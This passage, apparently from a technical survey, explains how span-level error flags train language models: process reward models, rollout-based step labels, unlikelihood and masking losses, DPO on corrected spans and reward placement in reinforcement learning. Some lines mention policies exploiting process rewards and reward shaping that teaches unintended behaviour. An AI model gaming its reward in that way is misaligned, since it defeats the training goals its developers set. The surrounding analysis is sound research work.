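Jia and colleagues trained on 445,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd but discarded the dataset's automatic step labels. They tested on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on correct ones, and is unrelated to the overlap measures used for spans.

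LCA averaged 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The next best method, PQM, which learns to rank the steps of a solution, averaged 38.1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, LCA reached 37.6, compared with 30.9 for ImplicitPRM, which derives step scores from the changes training makes to a model's probabilities.

| Method and model size | School arithmetic | Competition problems (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
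|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA, 7B | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| PQM, 7B | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 |
| LCA, 3B | 48.4 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 29.4 |
| ImplicitPRM, 3B | 54.8 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 |

The larger model's lead comes entirely from the two easier sets. On Omni-MATH, the hardest, it found the first error in only 11% of wrong solutions. Its lead also depends partly on how Jia and colleagues chose the temperature. The training data had no step labels, so they tried 20 values and kept the one that did best on ProcessBench's MATH problems. Without those problems, the lead over PQM shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. The smaller model's lead hardly changes.

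Jia and colleagues used PRM800K to test more directly how much it helps to know where an error is. They took 30,000 solutions, half with errors, and reduced the human step labels to one label per solution, which recorded whether it contained any error. At a temperature of 0.2, LCA scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, closely matching a model trained on all the step labels, but that temperature was the best of those they compared on the same benchmark. A similar test on 14 subjects, including law and chemistry, used separate data to choose the temperature. LCA scored 46.0 on that test, against 49.5 with full step labels.

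These results suggest that one reliable verdict per solution can replace most of the information in step labels. However, someone still has to check every step to be sure that a solution contains no error. Checking only the final answer takes much less work but gives a different label.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, perhaps because a second mistake cancels the first. If the outcome is the only label, the bag counts as clean, and training lowers the score of the wrong step.

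In a study by Zheng and colleagues, annotators looked at solutions with right answers and found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for school arithmetic, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, then, a solution with a right answer is about as likely to contain a wrong step as not.

Jia and colleagues tested the effect by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions in their PRM800K data with flawed ones still labelled correct. The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The 20% limit covers the rate of such flawed solutions on MATH but not the higher rates on olympiad problems. The replacements were also random, whereas a policy may repeat the same flawed shortcut because it keeps producing right answers. If that shortcut is nearly always labelled correct, the labelling errors are unlikely to average out during training.

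In a separate experiment, Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model to label whole solutions and trained smaller reward models on those labels. The smaller models did noticeably better than models trained on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the labels' better handling of solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

### Labels estimated from rollouts

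Many developers avoid both human labels and the bag assumption by estimating step labels from rollouts. A language model, the completer, finishes the solution K times from a given prefix, and software counts the correct final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual labels. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does.

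Both labels estimate the completer's chance of success, which is a value function rather than a judgement of correctness. Suppose that the chance from some prefix is q. The hard label then calls the prefix correct with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

With eight rollouts and a success probability q of 10% for each, a prefix gets a "correct" label 57% of the time. This applies both to a flawed prefix that the completer sometimes repairs and to a flawless prefix of a problem that the completer usually fails. No number of rollouts can distinguish the two, because the label depends only on q. If the completer is the policy that writes "50" after "180 / 3 =" 98 times in 100, the correct text up to the equals sign gets a "wrong" label 85% of the time.

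Small samples add random error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a model can fit this noise if it is trained on the observed share of successes as if that were the true probability, and recommends treating the label as a count of successes out of K. The count also helps indicate how far to trust a positive label, since *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives that false positives become less likely as the number of successes rises.

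*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. The rollout labels placed the error too early mostly on questions that the completer could rarely solve. They placed it too late when the completer repaired the first mistake and failed only after more mistakes had accumulated. On questions that the completers usually solved, the labels tended to be roughly right but late.

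Ding and colleagues therefore divide each step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole question, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves a question 10% of the time both from scratch and after a given step, the step has done no harm and scores 1. They also use soft labels for the steps just before the apparent error. A model trained this way scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 19.9 for the same base model when it was only prompted to look for errors. Jia and colleagues obtained only 29.1 when they applied the method to Math-Shepherd with a different completer, so the result depends heavily on the completer and the data.

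Human labels have done much better than plain rollout labels. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues reached 56.5 on ProcessBench with PRM800K's human labels, and Jia and colleagues reached 27.8 with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The training solutions also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found rollout labels worse than human labels and a language model's judgements. To fix this, it kept only solutions where the model judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and training on them worked about as well as using the judge's labels on all of them.

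Another way to judge the step itself is to compare it with a reference solution. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), a language model matches each step to the relevant parts of the reference solution, explains the match and labels the step in one pass. This used less than half as many tokens as a search over rollouts. The method needs a good reference solution for every problem, which developers have for textbook mathematics but not for most of the text that people flag.

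### Solutions that correct themselves

Newer models often notice their own mistakes. A better version of the train solution might read:

> its speed is 180 / 3 = 50 km/h. No, 180 / 3 is 60. In 4 hours it covers 240 km.

The first sentence is still wrong, but the answer is right. If every prefix after the first error counts as wrong, the correction and the right answer count as wrong too. Using such a label as a penalty would discourage the model from correcting itself.

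Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, ask instead whether the reasoning contains an error that is still unresolved. For each step, their model estimates a break probability b_t, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability r_t, that it resolves an existing one. The probability g_t that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

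$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,r_t, \qquad g_0 = 1$$

Suppose the model gives the first of three sentences a break probability of 0.9 and the other two a break probability of 0.05 each. It also gives the second sentence a repair probability of 0.8. The probability that the reasoning is sound is then 0.10 after the first sentence, 0.82 after the second, and 0.77 after the third. Without repair, it would end at 0.09.

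The difference matters when the only label is that the final answer is right. Without repair, the loss can fall only if the break probabilities fall, so training teaches the model that "180 / 3 = 50" was fine. In this example, the push on the first sentence's raw break score is −0.90 without repair and −0.02 with it, because the second sentence already accounts for the right answer despite the bad start.

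A model can learn little about repairs from PRM800K, because its annotators stopped at the first error. Gan and colleagues therefore combined a fifth of its step labels with three times as many solutions labelled only by outcome, which a model judge had filtered. A model trained on both scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, against 58.3 with the step labels alone and 56.2 with the outcome labels alone. Holding the repair probability at zero lowered the score to 64.5, so most of the gain came from combining the two kinds of label, and modelling repairs added a little.

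They also trained a policy with these scores, using them only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong, since GRPO would have learned nothing from those problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for GRPO alone. Rewards from a plain classifier trained on step labels gave 59.0%, slightly below the untrained policy's 59.2%. Accurate step labels evidently don't guarantee a useful reward. How training combines the scores also matters. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes the exploitation of process rewards mainly to summing future rewards.

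Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted claims from the text before scoring it. A drop in the error score from one version to the next would then give credit to the step that made the correction. They describe this only as a possible extension and report no experiment.

### From the wrong step to the wrong token

A first-error label identifies the first incorrect step but not which token in that step is wrong. Process reward models don't identify the token either, because they usually produce one score at the end of each step.

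Applying prefix labels to tokens would narrow the search. In the original train solution, the text is correct before the flagged sentence and wrong after it, so the change must occur at one of nine tokens. This leaves nine possibilities, compared with 511 for an ordinary span flag.

Prefix labels would also help separate "50" from "km/h", which flags on whole sentences cannot do. The prefixes ending in "50" and "km/h" are both wrong, so a classifier can correctly give both a score of 1. The score then rises at "50" and stays level at "km/h", so "50" gets all the blame. This only works if the text up to the equals sign also appears in enough correct solutions, which is again the condition that M expresses.

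Some flagged steps have no such turning point. A step that PRM800K's annotators rejected as unreasonable may contain no false statement, and a missing justification becomes apparent only when the step ends without it. Even when there is a turning point, a token-level scorer must judge half-finished sentences, which is harder than judging complete steps. The experiments by Jia and colleagues and by Gan and colleagues measured scores only for steps, so they do not show how reliably such a rise would occur at the decisive token.

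## Training a model directly on flagged text

A developer can also skip the scoring model and fine-tune the policy on the flagged text. Training then doesn't rely on a scoring model to find errors in new text, which models can do poorly. When Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro mark errors in new translations, its marks reached a character-level F1 of only 19% against human marks. The drawback is that the policy learns only from mistakes that someone has already marked, often in another model's output.

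Their own method, Training with Annotations (TWA), dates from 2024. It was the first to fine-tune translation models directly on MQM error spans.

### The losses in TWA

Marks cover characters, so they must be converted to tokens for training. TWA counts a token as flagged if any of its characters lies inside the mark. *ROSS* (2026), which trains models on selected parts of their own output, uses the same rule. Under this rule, a carelessly placed boundary can flag extra text. For example, a mark on "= 50 k" flags all of "km/h". *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead flags a word only if the mark covers more than half of it, which would leave "km/h" unflagged.

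Each flagged span then gets a weight |w| based on its MQM points, with only 0.1 for minor punctuation. Writing p_t for the probability that the policy gives token t after its prefix, the loss on the span is

$$L_{\text{span}} = -|w|\,\log(1-p_{\text{span}}), \qquad p_{\text{span}}=\prod_{t\in\text{span}}p_t$$

This is an unlikelihood loss. It is large when the policy is likely to write the span and falls to zero when the policy would never write it.

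Unflagged tokens before the first flagged span get the ordinary training loss, −log p_t, which makes them more likely. Unflagged tokens after that span get no loss because they are off-trajectory. Later flagged spans are also off-trajectory, but they still get the penalty.

In the train example, Ann's flag covers the whole first sentence. No text precedes it, and TWA skips the second sentence, so training on this response only makes the first sentence less likely. Ben's flag covers only "50", so the policy also learns from the seven correct tokens before it.

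### How the span penalty shares the blame

Zhang and colleagues penalized the whole span so that the policy could learn which tokens in it to avoid. They argue for this with examples, but the formula also shows how the penalty is split among the tokens. The calculations below follow from the formula and are not in their paper.

A token's logit, z_t, is the raw score that the policy converts into a probability. An unlikelihood loss on each token separately, −log(1 − p_t), pushes the token's own logit down with strength

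$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_t}\big[-\log(1-p_t)\big]=\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{1-p_t}=p_t$$

For the span loss with a weight of 1, raising z_t raises log p_t at the rate 1 − p_t, and therefore raises p_span at the rate p_span(1 − p_t). The downward push is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{span}}}{\partial z_t}=\frac{p_{\text{span}}}{1-p_{\text{span}}}\,(1-p_t)$$

The fraction is the same for every token in the span, so each token's blame is proportional to 1 − p_t. Suppose the policy gives "dis" a probability of 0.2 after "a blessing in", and "guise" a probability of 0.95 after "dis". The token-wise penalty pushes "dis" down by 0.20 and "guise" by 0.95, so it falls mostly on the token that Zhang and colleagues want to protect. The span's probability, p_span, is 0.19, and the span penalty pushes "dis" down by 0.19 and "guise" by 0.01.

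The span penalty thus treats the token the policy was least sure of as the decisive one. That is reasonable for "disguise", but it fails when the policy is confident in its mistake. If the policy that writes "50" after "180 / 3 =" 98 times in 100 gives each of the other eight tokens a probability of 0.9, the span penalty pushes each of them down by 0.07 and "50" by only 0.01. *TTPO* (2026) does nearly the opposite with failed geometry solutions. It penalizes only confident errors, such as the claim that a horizontal line is vertical, and not the correct arithmetic around them.

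Long flags are a separate problem because the push on each token shrinks as the span gets longer. If a flagged span has twenty tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, p_span is about 0.0008 and the push on each token is about 0.0002. With five such tokens, the push on each is 0.06, about 250 times as strong. Flagging a long paragraph therefore teaches the policy almost nothing through this loss. The push shrinks less when the policy gives the flagged tokens a high probability. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each still get a push of 0.03 per token.

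How much this matters depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues report that about 11% to 14% of the tokens in their training translations were flagged. The translations averaged about 40 tokens, so each had about five flagged tokens on average. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* gives span lengths for RAGTruth, a collection of answers with the invented content marked. The median span is five tokens and the mean is 9.4, but the 9.2% of spans with more than 20 tokens must contain at least a fifth of all the flagged tokens.

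### What TWA achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested TWA on a translation model with 602 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model on about 28,000 English to German and 31,000 Chinese to English translations. These came from other systems' submissions to WMT in 2020 and 2021, and professional translators had marked them. The researchers then evaluated the model on texts from WMT23 with MetricX, an automatic measure of translation error (lower is better).

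For English to German, TWA scored 2.94. Plain fine-tuning on the same translations scored 3.57, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse translations, scored 3.79. For Chinese to English, TWA and DPO scored about the same, at 4.09 and 4.07, though DPO scored far lower on COMET, a second automatic metric.

The next table adds the parts of TWA one at a time.

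| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Fine-tuning on all tokens | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Unflagged tokens only | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| With the span penalty added | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| Off-trajectory tokens skipped as well (TWA) | 2.94 | 4.09 |

The span penalty modestly improved English-to-German translation and made no significant difference for Chinese to English. Skipping off-trajectory tokens accounts for about 60% of TWA's lead over plain fine-tuning in English to German. In Chinese to English, skipping them left MetricX unchanged and slightly lowered the COMET score. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the results differ between the two language pairs.

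A simpler method did nearly as well as TWA. When the training data also included human translations, which count as free of errors, Zhang and colleagues discarded every translation with a flag and fine-tuned on the rest. For English to German, this scored 2.95, against 2.88 for TWA and 3.16 for training on everything (lower is better). Discarding the flagged translations therefore achieved about three quarters of TWA's gain over training on everything, using the flags only to tell whether a translation had any error.

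No people judged the final translations. MetricX was trained on the same WMT annotations as TWA, which could favour TWA. However, TWA also ranked first for English to German on COMET, which was not trained on those annotations.

The ablations don't test how the span penalty divides blame among tokens, because none of them compares it with unlikelihood on each token. Zhang and colleagues did replace the unlikelihood loss with negative likelihood, log p_span, and the error rose from 2.94 to 3.48 in English to German and from 4.09 to 4.73 in Chinese to English. But the push from negative likelihood is 1 − p_t, so both losses divide blame in the same proportions. Negative likelihood lacks only the fraction p_span/(1 − p_span), which weakens the penalty as the span becomes unlikely. The result therefore supports a penalty that fades, even though the same fading makes long flags nearly useless.

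Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) also found evidence for a penalty that fades, in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. They had GPT-4o mark unsupported spans in about 112,000 summaries and trained four models of one to eight billion parameters. Token-wise unlikelihood worked better than gradient ascent (another name for negative likelihood) and was less sensitive to the weight given to flagged text. It also worked better than fine-tuning a copy of the model on bad summaries and subtracting the resulting change in its parameters. But GPT-4o also supplied one of the three automatic scores, and they did not try a span-wise penalty.

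### Where the removed probability goes

An unlikelihood loss doesn't specify which tokens gain the probability that it takes from the flagged one. If the flagged token has probability p, the loss raises the logit of every other token k in the vocabulary in proportion to that token's own probability:

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\big[-\log(1-p)\big]=\frac{p}{1-p}\,p_k$$

The most likely alternative therefore gets the largest boost, whether or not it is right. Suppose that after "180 / 3 =" the policy assigns a probability of 0.6 to "50", 0.3 to "45", which is also wrong, and 0.1 to the correct answer, "60". The table shows what happens if training adjusts the three logits directly, in small steps, until the probability of "50" falls to 0.01.

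| | "50" | "45" | "60" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the unlikelihood loss | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Removing "50" and rescaling the rest | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The penalty has removed one wrong answer but also made the right one less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, because the penalty squeezes probability into whatever was already most likely. In a real model the tokens share parameters, so the effect can also spread to other prefixes.

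Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, use the last row of the table as the training target. After a given prefix, the new distribution should be the old one with the flagged token removed and the rest rescaled:

$$p^{\text{new}}(k)\;\propto\;p^{\text{old}}(k)\cdot\mathbf{1}[k\text{ is not flagged}]$$

If the next token has no flag, the target is the old distribution. At every position, training minimizes the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the target, which measures how far apart the two are. This is practical because the model already computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position.

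They tested the method on T5, a model with 220 million parameters, using software in place of human annotators. Before training, 21% of its news summaries contained invented details. When training cut that rate by at least three quarters, negative likelihood raised the number of repeated words in the test summaries from 76 to 1,297. Unlikelihood raised it only to 127 but introduced 324 stray "??" marks, up from none in the original model. A version of targeted negative training that differed from these methods only in its loss on flagged tokens produced 99 repeated words and 67 stray marks.

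Both older losses were used alongside ordinary training on the unflagged tokens. Without that training, the model produced only broken text after a few steps. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) had already found that penalties on bad chatbot replies had to be combined with ordinary training to preserve the model's abilities.

Staying close to the original model makes it harder to remove errors. On a one-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, targeted negative training struggled to remove more than half of the hallucinations. The older losses removed more but produced many more broken sentences. Rescaling also doesn't supply the right answer. In the last row of the table, "45" is still three times as likely as "60", so a reader would have to flag "45" in a later round.

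Targeted negative training also doesn't identify which token in a span is to blame. It treats every token in a flagged phrase as unacceptable, including the first, so it would set the target for "guise" after "dis" to zero. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi acknowledge that this is a simplification, because the first tokens of a bad phrase can also begin a good one.

### Leaving tokens out of training

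A milder option is to mask the flagged tokens, as Rathi and Radford did in one of their filters. Masked tokens are left out of the loss but stay in the text, so the model still uses them to predict later tokens.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, compared masking with token-wise unlikelihood. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, a small open model, on four billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence, and every token took its sentence's label. They then measured perplexity on harmless Reddit posts; lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Masking gave 17.14, about the same as training on harmless sentences alone (17.19), but unlikelihood gave 17.91.

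The difference is consistent with copied labels marking some harmless tokens as bad. Masking a harmless token only loses some training data, while penalizing it makes the model worse at ordinary text. Wang and colleagues applied unlikelihood only to sentences that the classifier scored above 0.99 for toxicity, because penalizing more doubtful sentences slightly degraded the model. They could also mask the doubtful sentences.

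Masking can also reduce a behavior the model already has. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues taught OLMo facts about invented authors while trying to stop it from writing their names. The untrained model used a name in 57.5% of its answers, often copying it from the question. Training with the names masked cut this to 4.1%, and unlikelihood training cut it to 1.5%. The trained models wrote "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject. A model can't avoid a wrong number in the same way, because something has to follow the equals sign.

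Researchers disagree about whether to mask the tokens after an error. TWA masks them. Targeted negative training keeps them because Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi found in early tests that they helped hold the model near its original behaviour. The two findings are compatible, because if TWA kept the tokens, it would train the model to make them more likely, whereas targeted negative training only trains the model to preserve its original predictions there. Wang and colleagues also train on harmless text that follows toxic text, because they want the model to understand toxic text when a user writes it.

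Later text is most valuable when it corrects the error. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trains coding agents on records of successful repairs, which often contain failed commands that the agent later fixed. It masks the steps that produced error messages but trains on the recovery, and the masking improved results by more than two percentage points. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly masks a wrong first answer and trains on the critique and revision that follow. In the self-correcting version of the train solution, TWA would skip "No, 180 / 3 is 60", the sentence most worth learning if the policy keeps making the mistake. Skipping later text makes more sense for a translation model, which doesn't go back to repair a bad phrase.

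### Training on corrected spans

A correction tells the policy where the removed probability should go. DPO can use one by treating the corrected text y⁺ as preferred to the original y⁻. Its loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻.

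The formula has no term for token-level credit, but a pair of sentences that differ in one place provides it. Suppose the flagged sentence is corrected to "its speed is 180 / 3 = 60 km/h". The first seven tokens are the same in both sentences and follow the same prefixes, so their terms cancel exactly. Training raises the probability of "60" and lowers that of "50". It also raises the probability of "km/h" after "= 60" and lowers it after "= 50", but these two changes largely offset each other if the model treats the two contexts similarly. Most of the update therefore falls on the token that changed.

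In *MT-RewardTree*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) used software to build translation pairs of this kind. The two translations in each pair share a prefix and diverge at a single token, and the researchers used an automatic metric to determine which token leads to better translations. A model trained on these pairs with DPO picked the better next token 66% of the time, compared with 57% for one trained on ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the new training pairs, which gives the first model an advantage.

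The two responses in an ordinary pair are separate texts, so little cancels between them, and DPO penalizes the correct sentences in the worse response and rewards the wrong ones in the better response. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves both kinds of sentence out of the loss, using sentence labels from a model that detects false statements. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct sentences on new questions rose from 49% to 78%, compared with 68% for DPO without the mask. However, the same detector graded that test. On FactScore, an independent measure, the mask added only about two points (25.6% against 23.4%). The trained model also stated fewer facts in biographies, with wrong facts per answer falling from 32 to 15 and correct ones from 17 to 12.

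A model can write the corrections instead of people. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark what they disliked in answers from Llama 3.1 8B and say why. The same model then rewrote the marked spans one at a time, from left to right, and each version was paired with the one before it. The 277 marked answers produced 1,303 pairs. The marked passages averaged about 80 words, which is far too long for TWA's span penalty, but rewriting doesn't depend on the probability of the whole span.

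Marking and comparing two answers took 455 seconds, 9% longer than comparing them alone. People then judged the trained models in 263 comparisons. The table gives the models' Elo scores, which are computed from wins and losses.

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Comparisons of two answers | 1465 |
| First marked span rewritten | 1525 |
| All marked spans rewritten at once | 1612 |
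| One span at a time, same number of pairs | 1620 |
| One span at a time, all pairs | 1634 |

Rewriting clearly beat comparison, but the last three rows are too close to separate. Smaller edits should give more precise token-level credit, but the experiment does not show that this precision improved the model. Agreement between annotators on exact spans was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of varied tastes, since annotators did not have to mark everything they would object to. No one checked that each rewrite was an improvement, and the model can only make corrections within its ability.

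Pairs that are almost identical can also make training unstable. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on the stepwise edits could make the model degenerate badly, and used a variant that tends to lower the probability of both texts, the original more than the rewrite. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains one way this degeneration can happen. DPO only widens the gap between the probabilities of two responses, so both can become less likely while a third becomes more likely. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst phase of training, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

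They trace the effect to pairs whose two responses the model represents in similar ways. Removing those pairs prevented the fall in refusals. A developer who trains on span edits can't easily remove them, because the similarity between the original and edited text is what makes span edits useful.

Corrections also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) uses professional corrections to the output of older translation systems at Amazon to train a much stronger model with 120 billion parameters. The corrected texts were mostly worse than the new model's own translations, though better in style. The loss therefore has three parts. The first lowers the probability of both the older system's output and its correction, but lowers that of the output more. The second adds a penalty if the model's own earlier translation becomes less likely. The third is a KL term at every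 token, which limits where the removed probability can go.

For English to Hindi, the share of translations passing all seven quality checks rose by 14.9 percentage points, while ordinary DPO lowered it by 0.4 points. Leaving out the token-level term cut the gain to 7.4 points. Professional translators measured a gain of 13.8 points. But the model learned mainly style and punctuation from the corrections, and the share of translations that the professionals passed for accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

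## Placing a span's reward in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on flagged text teaches the policy only about mistakes that somebody has already marked. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses and a reward model trained on flags scores each sentence, so training can also penalize mistakes that no person has read. Each score covers a whole sentence, so a developer has to decide which tokens receive the reward and how the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages, the numbers that multiply each token's gradient.

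### Three placements

Suppose the reward model flags the first sentence of the train solution, and the penalty for a flag is one point. The developer could apply the full penalty to each of the sentence's nine tokens, split it equally among them, or apply all of it to the last token, "km/h".

The effect depends on how the algorithm uses these charges. It may use them directly as advantages. More often it gives each token its return, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, because a token can't affect earlier rewards. The table shows both.

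| Placement | Total | Direct: "its" | Direct: "50" | Direct: "km/h" | Return: "its" | Return: "50" | Return: "km/h" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty on every token | −9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −9 | −2 | −1 |
| Equal shares | −1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −1 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Full penalty on the last token | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If every flagged token gets the full penalty, the total depends on the flag's length. A flag on the whole nine-token sentence totals −9, while a flag on only "= 50 km/h" totals −3, so the same mistake is penalized three times as much when the flag is wider. Using returns makes this worse, because the harmless first word of the sentence gets −9 and the wrong number only −2.

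Equal shares keep the total penalty at one point, but the share that falls on "50" still depends on the flag, at 0.11 under the nine-token flag and 0.33 under the three-token one. Returns add another distortion. Under the nine-token flag, seven shares arrive before "50", so its return includes only two ninths of the penalty, while the return for a mistake in the sentence's second token would include eight ninths. The policy would therefore learn that mistakes late in a sentence are penalized less than early ones.

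With returns, putting the whole penalty on the span's last token is the most sensible of the three choices, because every token that could have caused the flag gets the full penalty, regardless of the sentence's length or where the mistake is. Tokens in earlier sentences get it too, but those in the second sentence don't, because they come after the reward. A single reward at the end of the response would have penalized the second sentence's tokens as well. Last-token placement looks like the worst choice if the penalties serve directly as advantages, since "km/h" gets the whole penalty and "50" none.

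### The change in the probability of a flag

Placing the reward on the last token still treats "its" and "50" alike. To distinguish them, the algorithm has to compare the actual outcome with the predicted outcome at each point.

Consider one sentence on its own. Let q_t be the probability, given the text before token t, that the policy will finish the sentence in a way that earns a flag. If a flagged sentence has a reward of −1 on its last token, the expected reward before token t is V(s_t) = −q_t. Putting this into the formula for the advantage gives, for every token except the last,

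$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = -(q_{t+1}-q_t)$$

The formula also holds for the last token if we set q to 1 after a flagged sentence and 0 after a clean one. A token's advantage is therefore how much it lowers the probability of a flag.

Suppose the policy gets the division wrong three times in ten, and the reward model flags exactly those sentences. The probability of a flag stays at 0.3 through "its speed is 180 / 3 =", so those seven tokens have an advantage of zero. Writing "50" raises the probability to 1.0, which gives that token an advantage of −0.7. The next token, "km/h", leaves it at 1.0 and has an advantage of zero. If the policy writes "60" instead of "50", the probability falls to zero and "60" has an advantage of +0.3. Over ten responses, the three advantages of −0.7 and seven of +0.3 sum to zero, because the advantage compares each token with the average over the tokens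 the policy might write at that point.

The changes in q add up to the difference between its first and last values, so the advantages in a flagged sentence total −0.7 here, however long the sentence is. Ten more harmless words after "km/h" would not change the total. The exact boundaries of the flag don't matter either, as long as the developer counts each flag once.

A token can also have a negative advantage without being wrong. If the policy makes more mistakes when it works in metres per second, the token that commits it to those units might raise the probability of a flag from 0.3 to 0.5 and so get an advantage of −0.2. This negative advantage is useful for training, since the choice of units made an error more likely, but it would mislead anyone who used the advantages to find the error in the text.

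Prefix labels, which record whether the text so far contains an error, give nearly the same training signal. They give "50" an advantage of −1 and "60" an advantage of 0, each 0.3 below the values above. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that subtracting any amount that depends only on earlier text leaves the average update unchanged. Both signals therefore train the policy in the same direction at this token. Prefix labels leave out only the added risk from choices such as the units.

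### How far back the blame goes

Nobody knows q exactly, so PPO works from a learned value model, which may be inaccurate. Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced for simulated robots and that PPO commonly uses for text, lets a developer choose how much to rely on it. Write δ_t for the one-step change r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), with V now the estimate. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the method computes

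$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0, each token gets only its own one-step change. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and each token gets all the reward that follows it minus the reward expected just before it. The table applies this to the flagged sentence. In the last two rows, the value model has learned that three in ten such sentences are flagged, but it can't check whether a division is correct, so its estimate stays at −0.3 throughout.

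| Value model | λ | "its" to "=" | "50" | "km/h" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.95 | −0.49 to −0.67 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Stuck at −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Stuck at −0.3 | 1 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

With an exact value model and λ = 0, the method recovers the target. At λ = 1, the seven tokens before the mistake get the same blame as "50", because the calculation includes everything that happened after them. This blame is noise that averages out over many responses, since the same tokens get +0.3 in the seven out of ten responses that contain "60". As under GRPO, it may not cancel out when responses are long or few.

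The fourth row shows a more serious problem. The stuck value model's estimate does not change at "50", so at λ = 0 the wrong number gets no penalty. More responses won't correct this unless the value model improves. At λ = 1 the harmless tokens are penalized along with "50", but the average update is right however bad the value model is. Schulman and colleagues regard this kind of bias as more harmful than noise, because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data. A low λ therefore makes sense only if the value model distinguishes "180 / 3 = 50" from "180 / 3 = 60".

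### Moving a reward without changing the goal

A developer who already has a scorer for unfinished text can use it to give rewards earlier. Adding these extra rewards is called reward shaping, and it can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

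Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and pays the agent the difference between potentials at each step. Without discounting, the extra reward is

$$F_t=\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

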